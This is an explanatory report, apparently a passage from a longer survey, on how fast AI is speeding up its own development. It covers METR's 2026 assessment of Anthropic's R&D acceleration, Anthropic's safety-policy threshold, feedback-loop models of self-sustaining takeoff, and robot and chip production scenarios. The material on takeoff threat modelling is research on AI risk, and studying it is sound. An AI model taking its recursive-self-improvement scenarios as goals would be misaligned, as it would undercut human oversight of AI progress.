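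Two research questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own methods. Some of the study's lead researchers are publicly sceptical of runaway self-improvement, which they disclose in the paper. The human authors had worked for months, and nobody gave a person the same six days and $3,000 as the agents, so the study can't show how a skilled researcher would have done under those limits. More time might not have helped the agents much, though, because the reviewers objected mainly to the agents' reasoning and choice of data, and the agents left resources unused.

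In these tests, AI systems did best when a program could score each attempt and worst when they had to decide what was worth trying. The speedrun fell in between because it has a clear score, but the easy gains have already been made. METR's central estimate is that the best model it tested was more cost-effective than people only on budgets below about $3,300.

How much this limits a takeoff depends on how much AI research needs that kind of judgement. Anthropic accepts that large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose goals, but argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. If 10% of tasks were open-ended, automating the rest could raise research output up to about 370-fold in Tadepalli's model, but only tenfold if nothing else could substitute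 for that 10%.

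## Measurements from inside AI companies

Researchers need a company's internal records to measure how much faster it develops models when its whole research staff uses AI every day, because controlled tests can't show this. Companies rarely share such records, but Anthropic let METR examine some of its own in the second half of 2026.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked on *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published it on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

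METR held about 15 interviews with key staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces METR's list of the other evidence, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, staff surveys, the amount of code written, and spending on AI agents. METR did not test the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

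The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. It estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had reported 1.7 for an earlier model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to the newer unreleased models that METR included.

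The real uncertainty is larger than that interval. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give values from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

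The figure is also a ratio of later to earlier progress, so an unusually slow earlier period makes it larger. METR sees reasons to think that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of the publicly visible acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors. If the earlier rate was a fifth below normal, using the normal rate instead would lower the figure from 1.9 to about 1.5.

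METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's early scores may understate how good its models were, which would make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so its own series might be more reliable.

METR's overall judgement draws on the redacted evidence as well as the index. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. Some of the team disagreed, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes.

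The index covers only well-specified tasks, whose answers can be checked, and METR is less sure how far the acceleration extends to broader, vaguer work. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. But the index could also understate progress. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

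### What caused the acceleration

METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute kept growing, but METR's data did not show it growing faster than before. For overall progress to double, the contribution from everything else would therefore have to more than double. If growth in training compute had supplied half of the earlier progress and still supplied the same amount, everything else would have to contribute three times as much as before.

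METR finds such a large acceleration surprising because research normally runs into diminishing returns, so other inputs would have had to grow remarkably fast. AI labour could be one of these inputs. Ordinary hiring could be another, and one employee told METR it was probably the biggest factor behind the speed-up. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

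METR judged that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. It reached this estimate by weighing the interviews, the internal data and the other possible causes rather than by using a formula, and it calls the result substantially uncertain. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had not agreed on AI's share.

If progress is twice as fast as before and AI explains 80% of the increase, progress without the additional help from AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before, so that help makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. With the same 80% share, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 implies that AI makes progress about 1.2 to 2.1 times as fast.

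The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano reach a less definite conclusion. Naam reports that they found faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, which leaves AI's share uncertain. The two findings are partly compatible, because running AI agents costs money, so an analysis of spending would count part of AI's contribution as growth in inputs.

The interviews help explain how AI sped up the work. One researcher said that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam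 McCandlish said METR's view was that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop further progress in the next 12 months, and saw no evidence of a significant one in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. Its understanding of these limits changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it is not confident in the result. It still concludes there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration.

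This finding is weak evidence on whether labour can replace experiment compute, because METR was assessing Anthropic, which expected to keep adding chips. A company with a fixed stock of chips could run short of experiment compute even if Anthropic did not. The finding is evidence against a bottleneck so severe that it would stop progress within a year despite the additional chips.

### The companies' own figures

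Anthropic publishes several series on how much of its work AI does. They have risen much faster than the capability index.

| Measure at Anthropic | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer per day, relative to 2024 | 1 | 8 in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Share of AI R&D that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August 2026 |
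| Average self-reported uplift | About 6-fold with Mythos 5 | About 12-fold with the best internal model in October 2026 |
| Growth of the capability index, relative to the period before October 2025 | 1 | 1.9 since October 2025 |

Anthropic published the share of work that Claude "leads" in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. The company counts work as led by Claude even though people supervise it. It used its own models to rate the work, so the series depends partly on how those models judge their own contribution. Like any share of tasks, the series also does not directly measure speed.

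Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that code output per engineer was roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because line counts don't measure quality.

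Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, has tried to convert the code figure into research uplift. He assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and applies several standard economic models of how coding combines with other work. All of them imply that coding agents alone more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Research output can grow much less than the amount of code. For example, if each 1% increase in code raises output by a third of 1%, eight times as much code only doubles output.

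The result depends on the assumption about quality. AI-written code can be longer than necessary. If half of the extra lines added nothing, the eightfold increase would become about 4.5-fold, and in the simple case the output would rise about 1.7-fold. Other researchers at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

OpenAI's figures come from its September 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, in which the company announced that it had built what it calls an automated research intern. The system can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the research priorities. The announcement suggests more independence than the company's data do. Help Net Security reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took an agent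 four to eight hours.

OpenAI also published monthly success rates for real research tasks of different lengths, and extended the series in November. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for a single period. Naam calculates from these that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His figure for OpenAI is higher than the company's own because he allowed for unclear instructions, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools.

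These times are much shorter than benchmarks suggest. METR time horizons estimated from capability scores are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure at the same success rate. Part of the gap arises because METR's times are those of generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the code can be up to ten times as fast. Naam argues that this is not enough to explain the gap, and that real research is much messier than benchmark tasks.

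He also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies. This is a reason to doubt any forecast that uses benchmark horizons as a direct measure of automated research, but it is weaker evidence against an acceleration. An agent that succeeds only half the time can still save a researcher a lot of time if its failures have minor consequences and are easy to spot. Researchers may also give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hold the measured success rate down.

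### How a 12-fold uplift can produce a twofold acceleration

The 12-fold figure comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, notes that the figure was double what employees had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and find it hard to judge how long work would have taken without AI.

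But even if the answers were accurate, they would be consistent with METR's estimate. Suppose every researcher did 12 times as much work with the same experiment compute. If labour and compute each have a weight of half in research, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, research input would be about 3.5 times as large. With a λ of 0.6, progress would be only about 2.1 times as fast.

The employees may also have been thinking only of the tasks they use AI for. If those tasks used to take half their time, doing them 12 times as fast makes the employees only about 1.8 times as fast overall.

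By the same reasoning, if the increase from sixfold to 12-fold were a real doubling of labour, it would make progress about 1.2 times as fast with the values above. Self-reported uplift at a company could therefore double within months while the pace of its progress changed too little to show up clearly in benchmark scores.

### From surveys to an official threshold

METR had already objected to this kind of evidence in May 2026, when it reviewed the section on automated R&D in Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey of how staff used its model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the answers provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

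METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the other evidence behind Anthropic's case, which included internal tests of AI research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Most of it was not public. The November assessment improved on this by using a long series of benchmark scores and by letting outsiders choose the analysis.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of capability progress. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but not by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

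These estimates are all too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR therefore found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the threshold. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

McCandlish wrote on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. On 9 November, in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company judged that this model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. The next day, it announced in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic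 based the announcement on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models.

Anthropic's announcement is a decision about how to apply a policy, and it rests largely on the same internal data METR used, so it is not a second measurement that confirms METR's.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

Once research is moving twice as fast, it will keep accelerating on its own only if each improvement speeds it up enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next one.

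Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of this feedback loop by splitting it into separate effects: how much a more capable AI system adds to research labour, how much the extra labour adds to research output, how much that output speeds up the discovery of better methods, and how much those methods improve the next system. Each effect is the percentage change in one quantity when the quantity before it rises by 1%. Multiplying the effects gives the strength of the whole loop.

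Some invented numbers show how quickly a gain can shrink on its way round:

- Software efficiency rises by 10%, which adds 5% to research labour because AI does only part of the work.
- Labour has a weight of half in research, so research input rises by 2.5%.
- With a λ of 0.6, this makes progress 1.5% faster.
- With a β of 0.4, the same 10% gain makes further progress about 4% slower, because the easier ideas are gone.

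Here the pace falls by about 2.5%, and the feedback would have to be almost three times as strong to keep the pace steady. The shortfall comes from multiplying several numbers below 1, although no single effect in the example is especially weak.

Using their own parameter values, Cunningham and colleagues find that the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Two METR researchers who co-wrote the paper describe the calibration as very loose and a first draft in their note on it. They are least certain about the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress.

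Naam did his own calculation in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) and concluded that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to produce an intelligence explosion.

METR's November findings bear on both estimates because they concern the link that Cunningham and colleagues know least about. The β of 0.4 from the example allows a rough comparison. If software efficiency rose tenfold over the year, AI would have had to speed up progress by a factor of about 2.5 just to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If Naam is right that the feedback is only a tenth to a fifth as strong as it needs to be, AI would have sped up progress by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.2. METR's central figures imply a factor of about 1.7.

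On these assumptions, the feedback is stronger than Naam calculated but still too weak to sustain an acceleration. But the assumptions matter a great deal. If the old yearly efficiency gain was tenfold, doubling the pace would make it 100-fold, which would change Naam's range to about 1.2 to 1.4 and the break-even point to about 6.3. A lower β would reduce the break-even point and could put it below METR's figure. The comparison also treats all progress as software progress.

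METR's estimate can't show whether the pace would keep rising without outside help, because Anthropic also hired more people and used more compute that year. The index gives a single average rate for the period since October 2025, which would look much the same whether progress had jumped once or was still speeding up. Brinsa reports that the newest unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump, but this doesn't establish whether the faster pace will keep rising. Repeated measurements would help, especially over a period when staff and compute grew little.

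*Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR, provides another check, using data from outside the companies. It examines public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. Because it measures finished results instead of test scores, developers can't improve the figures by tuning a model to a benchmark. Anyone can also check the data, unlike most of the evidence from Anthropic.

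But a count of discoveries measures something different from METR's assessment. The count can rise because more people use AI to search for software flaws or proofs, even if the AI is improving no faster than before. It can also miss an acceleration inside a company, since companies are least likely to publish the methods that speed up model development.

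## Engineering evidence on automating chips, power and factories

AI can speed up its own progress through hardware as well as software, though the hardware gains take longer to arrive. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops, which run through software, chip technology and chip production.

In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research at companies such as Nvidia (which designs chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which makes the machines that print their circuits). Better chips can run more AI researchers, which design still better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots also do the physical work, from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories.

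| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Estimated chance that this loop alone would keep accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Training a new model (about three months) | 50% |
| Chip technology | Chip research and design | Changing the factories (months) and printing a new stock of chips (about a year) | 65% |
| Chip production | Mining, construction and manufacturing | Building a chip factory (years) | 80% |

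A new chip design can sometimes go into production within weeks, but the new chips matter little until they make up a large part of the total stock. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every 12 months. If the number of chips grows at the same rate, manufacturers need about a year to print as many as already exist. An advance in chip-printing machines takes longer to have an effect, because ASML has to build the new machines and chipmakers have to install them.

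Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect AI to take over software research first, then chip research, then chip production. AI companies can collect data on their own software research and train on it. Chip research relies on specialists at other companies who pass on their skills through apprenticeship, and its experiments need physical equipment. Chip production also requires advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to progress.

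Physical industry is the slowest feedback loop, but it has the highest estimated chance of accelerating. Doubling the number of robots doubles how many more they can build, even if the design never changes, so any improvement in the design makes growth accelerate. Software improves only when researchers find new ideas, which become harder to find. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill also consider the case for self-improvement stronger for physical industry than for software.

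The percentages are rough judgements that leave out regulation and conflict. Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* explains the reasoning in words, based on mathematics by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden. Both also worked with Davidson on the 2026 growth model discussed below, so the two sources are not independent.

### From directed workers to robot factories

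In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) extend the chip production loop to all of industry and expect it to grow in three stages.

At first, AI directs human workers. It might watch them through phone cameras, advise them as they work and reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply a twofold gain from better individual work, a threefold gain from better-run firms and a twofold gain from office workers moving into manual jobs. The increase would happen only once, so it has no doubling time.

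The estimate could be too low or too high. One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that the estimate assumes worker quality is normally distributed, which would make it too low if a few workers are many times better than average. But the best firms may be more productive partly because they have the best workers, in which case multiplying the two gains would count part of the advantage twice and make the estimate too high.

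Next, robots replace the human workers. A large set of factories and machines must together be able to produce every part of the set, including more robots, but no single robot has to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would at first double about once a year.

In the last stage, tiny machines build whatever people or AI systems want, and the doubling time falls to days or weeks. The evidence for this comes from biology, where fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. These cases show that very fast reproduction is physically possible, but not that machines able to build a power station could reproduce that fast. Epoch AI's *The Missing Half of AI Futurism Debates* says that people rarely work out how hard such technologies would be to develop, and gives nanotechnology as an example.

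### How long capital takes to reproduce its own value

The one-year figure for robot factories comes from comparing what industrial equipment is worth with what it produces. Suppose a factory worth $1 billion adds $1 billion of value a year by making machinery and buildings. It could produce the equivalent of a second factory in a year. If it added only $500 million, it would need two years. So:

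doubling time = value of the capital / value it adds each year

American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which gives a doubling time of about 2.1 years. (Davidson and Hadshar print both figures in billions, evidently by mistake.) This is too optimistic because around half of the cost of producing capital is human labour, and the robots replacing it would also cost money. But Davidson and Hadshar think that running automated factories day and night would more than make up for this. They then assume that better management by AI would shorten the doubling time by another factor of two to four. Without that assumption, their estimate would be closer to two years than to one.

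They also ask how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours and is twice as productive would do work worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months.

That is too fast, because the price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. If a factory normally spreads its construction cost over ten years of output, robots that must reproduce the factory within one year have to cover ten times as much of that cost each year. Building factories quickly also costs more. After these corrections, Davidson and Hadshar again arrive at about a year. This is not entirely consistent with their appendix, which concludes that the first doublings would take "a few years".

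### Growth across a whole economy

Both calculations treat industry as a single sector, but a steel mill needs electricity, a power station needs steel, and both need machines that wear out. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) accounts for these links using official tables of what 402 American industries bought from one another in 2017 and the equipment each one held. He then uses a method devised by John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything they produced.

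Assuming full automation but no new technology, Binder also estimates a doubling time of about a year, or well under two years once construction time is included. Growth is much slower today because new factories are of little use without workers. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. In Binder's model, an automated economy that reinvested only half of its output would double every 20 months.

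This is better evidence than a rough ratio, but it isn't fully independent of the earlier estimate, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with helping to suggest their first method. Trammell and Korinek's review of economic models reaches the compatible conclusion that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth, while automating research alone might not.

Construction time has a large effect on how fast an economy can grow. Suppose an economy would double every year if new factories appeared instantly, but each factory takes two years to build. The doubling time then rises to two years, because the factories that open today come from investment made two years ago, when the economy was half as large. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts that gives the technical details of the input-output calculation, reports a growth rate of 0.63 a year, or a doubling about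 every 13 months, when buildings take six months and equipment takes just over one month. This estimate has existing equipment running at emergency levels. Six months is fast for building a factory, even in China.

The automated part of the economy would also start small. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, it reinvests everything it produces and receives a fixed share of GDP each year from the rest of the economy. Total output has doubled when the automated part produces as much as the old economy does. If it grows at a rate *g*, needs *k* dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output and receives a share *s* of GDP, this takes:

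ln(1 + *gk*/*s*) / *g* years

If the automated part doubles once a year (a *g* of 0.69) and *k* is 3, the first doubling of total output takes about 5.4 years when investors put in 5% of GDP and 3.5 years when they put in 20%. Quadrupling the investment shortens this by only about two years, because most of the growth comes from the automated factories themselves.

### From 100,000 robots to 1 billion

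Manufacturers had built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025, according to Davidson and Hadshar. Growing from 100,000 robots to 1 billion takes 13.3 doublings, which is about 13 years at one doubling a year or 3.3 years at one doubling a quarter.

The time robots take to double in number should fall as they become cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how quickly it will fall using data from other industries, where costs tend to drop by a steady percentage each time production doubles. They expect the growth rate of robots to double after every one to five doublings in their number. The figure for technology across the whole economy is about three, which is equivalent to the *r* of about 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues. An *r* that low would make a software loop fade, but robot numbers would keep growing even without better technology, so the improvements add to that growth.

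If the first doubling takes a year, the time to reach 1 billion robots depends on this number as follows:

| Doublings in the number of robots before their growth rate doubles | Years from 100,000 to 1 billion robots |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 9 |
| Growth rate never rises | 13.3 |

The row for ten doublings is slower than Davidson and Hadshar expect, but some chemical, energy and farming industries have improved that slowly.

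They also extend the trend to 100 trillion humanoids, roughly the number that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power. The doubling time falls to a few days on their conservative assumptions, a few hours on their median ones and less than a second on their aggressive ones. A robot population can't double in less than a second, so the trend must break before that point. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that some other kind of equipment, such as factories, may improve more slowly than robots and slow everything else down.

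### What robot makers can produce

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They consider this trend unreliable because it starts from a few hundred robots. Most humanoids can't yet do much useful work, so customers mainly buy them for research or marketing. Output of four-legged robots, which companies already use for inspection and security, reached about 81,000 and was doubling every ten months. Output of robotic arms, a mature product, was about 570,000 and took eight years to double. These counts don't measure how reliably the robots work, which matters more for automation than their number.

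A robot that could do most manual jobs would create far more demand. Denain and Rivière looked at wars to see how production might respond. The table converts their growth figures into doubling times.

| Product | Growth per year before the shock | Growth per year after it | Doubling time after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.6-fold | 4.5-fold | 6 months |
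| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.3-fold | 1.9-fold | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.7-fold | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold | 30 months |

Several of these wartime industries grew faster than the one doubling a year Binder calculates, because governments redirected workers, materials and car factories to them from the rest of the economy. A robot industry could grow the same way at first, but an entire economy has nowhere else to draw from. The wartime cases are therefore better evidence for a fast start than for many years of doubling.

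The time it takes to build factories limits how soon growth could begin. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic for a robot factory in China if money is no object, although 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries a new factory takes at least two years, but converting an existing car plant can take only six to ten months. To produce 10 million humanoids a year, manufacturers would need about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. They would need about 40,000 workers to build the plants and up to 120,000 to run them, which is a small workforce by the standards of the car industry.

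Most humanoid robot parts are plentiful, except for the precision reducer, a gearbox that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers. The world makes about 3 million of one type each year, and each robot in Denain and Rivière's design uses six of that type, so current output could supply at most 500,000 humanoids a year if nobody else bought any. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs. Denain and Rivière expect production to grow, though, because making reducers requires far less precision than making chips and no clean rooms.

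Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, though this would require output to double roughly every seven months from 2025. Even if output reached 10 million a year and then doubled annually, the total would take another six years to reach 1 billion. They assume that ordinary human managers run the expansion and leave out robots helping to build more robots, so their figures are most informative about the first few years.

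Chips and electricity would probably expand more slowly than robots. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that building a new chip factory takes years. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, because the sector is already large and needs a lot of capital. Any wait for permits or a grid connection would add to that. A company could have robots and chip designs ready well before it had the electricity to run many more chips.

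### Raw materials, dexterity, skill and regulation

Shortages of raw materials have not stopped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used less or improved mining. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to continue, and point out that the human body is a capable machine made from abundant elements. Binder adds that mining is only about 1% of output, so even large cost increases would slow growth only slightly. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* replied that extracting today's output of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. That calculation is quick and extreme, but it shows that a few materials can be hard to replace even when the average cost is small. Binder expects oil to run short first, and calculates that an economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

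Robots also have to be dexterous enough to do the work. Binder argues that hardware isn't the obstacle, since people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s. Factories could also mount tools on robotic arms instead of designing hands to hold them. Denain and Rivière note that warehouse work and light manufacturing don't require full dexterity. This makes it plausible that AI could control such machines well. Binder says that so far, robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

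Some tasks may take longer to automate. Binder replies that if people still have to do one task in 20, they can leave the other 19 to machines, and production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. He expects the remaining tasks to be automated by then.

A 20-fold expansion at one doubling a year would take about 4.3 years. Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that, historically, about 2% of the tasks not yet automated have become automated each year, although they call the measurement heroic and made it with an AI research tool. At that rate, only about 8% of the remaining tasks would be automated by the time production needed more workers. So Binder's reply depends on AI automating tasks many times faster than earlier technologies did. That speed may be reasonable if AI can do all cognitive work, but his tables provide no evidence for it.

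Much of the knowledge used in factories is not written down. A book review in American Affairs argues that production knowledge comes from long practice, and that a country that loses it cannot work it out again from first principles. Denain and Rivière's account of reducers fits this view. Chinese suppliers, assemblers and customers work close together, so they improve their products faster than widely spread Japanese competitors. AI could record skilled workers with cameras and sensors, as Davidson and Hadshar suggest, and every robot could then use what one had learned. But somebody must first collect the recordings, and few people have the most specialised skills, such as those used in chipmaking. Tacit skill would therefore slow the early doublings more than the later ones.

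Regulation could delay construction in the same years, just as local opposition has stopped data-centre projects in the United States. Binder thinks regulation could delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it, because construction would move to wherever governments allowed it. This argument is more convincing for robot factories than for advanced chips. The supply chain for those chips runs through Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, so restrictions in one of those places could be hard to avoid for years.

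### How software and chip research feed each other

A software loop too weak to accelerate on its own might still accelerate if AI also speeds up chip research. More efficient software and better chips both increase the supply of AI labour, which both fields can use. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model this as an innovation network, in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. Higher economic output also pays for more research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

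A simplified version with only two fields, software and chips, and a fixed research budget shows how this works. Let *f* be the percentage by which research labour in a field rises when AI labour rises by 1%. It is 1 if AI does all the research and zero if AI does none. Progress accelerates if:

(*r* × *f* for software) + (*r* × *f* for chips) > 1

Suppose that *r* is 0.8 for software and 5 for chips.

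| Automation | Software term | Chip term | Total | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All software research, no chip research | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | Fades |
| 5% of chip research, no software research | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Fades |
| All software research, 5% of chip research | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1.05 | Accelerates |
| 50% of software research, 15% of chip research | 0.4 | 0.75 | 1.15 | Accelerates |

Automating a little chip research has a large effect because the returns to chip research have been so high. The value of 5 for these returns is close to the historical estimates, which also count spending on equipment. If the return to labour alone were 3, full automation of software research and 5% automation of chip research would give a total of 0.95, and progress would fade.

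Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. Growth became infinite within six years when software research was fully automated and other sectors were 5% automated. Ord's argument about generation time is a reason not to take that result literally, since each chip factory takes years to build.

### When physical automation affects takeoff speed

If software alone accelerates sharply, physical automation has little effect on the speed of the takeoff. In the worked examples with *r* above 1, progress reached ten times its starting pace after about 17 to 28 months. A chip factory that a company started building on the first day might not be open by then. More chips would matter once software neared its limits.

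Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill guess, with large uncertainty, that software efficiency could rise about a trillion-fold before it reaches physical limits. Better chip technology might add a further million-fold gain, and making more chips on Earth another 100,000-fold. The software figure is the least certain, because more than half of its roughly twelve factors of ten depend on a guess about how far software could surpass the human brain's efficiency at learning.

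If software progress stalls early, further AI progress depends much more on chips, power and factories. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe one scenario in which software efficiency rises rapidly by about 1,000-fold, then progress slows and accelerates again only after a long industrial expansion. In another, software and chip design never accelerate on their own, so progress continues at about its 2020 to 2024 pace until robots and automated factories speed it up.

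Even then, automated factories might not make the supply of AI chips grow faster at first. If Nvidia's revenue is a fair guide, that supply already doubles about once a year, which is as fast as Binder's fully automated economy. The current pace depends on the chip industry taking a growing share of investment, electricity and skilled labour, which can't continue indefinitely. At first, physical automation might keep the growth going after those inputs would otherwise have run short.

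Chip research could affect the pace sooner because it needs no robots. If *r* for software is just below 1, a little automation of chip research could make progress accelerate instead of fade. But it takes a year to make as many new chips as already exist, so that acceleration would take years to build up.

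## What secrecy hides and how fast knowledge spreads anyway

A chip factory takes years to copy, but a company can use a rival's software idea as soon as it understands the idea, so companies have good reason to hide their methods. This secrecy changes how fast each company advances. If companies also hide their progress from governments and the public, they delay any decision to slow down, even if the research itself is unaffected.

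### How secrecy changes the pace

Jones's growth equation gives a rough idea of what happens when companies stop sharing. Suppose one company employs half of a field's researchers, three rivals employ a sixth each, and λ is 0.6. If all four share everything, each advances at the pace of the whole field. If nobody shares anything, the leader at first advances at 66% of that pace and each rival at 34%. All four slow down because they have to make the same discoveries separately, but the leader pulls ahead.

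The leader does better still if it alone stops publishing. It can keep the full pace by using its rivals' work, while the rivals, who still share with one another, slow to 66% of that pace. So each company gains an advantage over the others by hiding its methods, although the field advances fastest when everybody publishes.

Automated research would make secrets more valuable. More efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and if its rivals don't learn the method, only that company has the extra researchers to look for the next improvement.

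### How far behind rivals are

No company keeps everything secret, and the time others take to catch up gives some idea of how well it keeps its secrets. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones.

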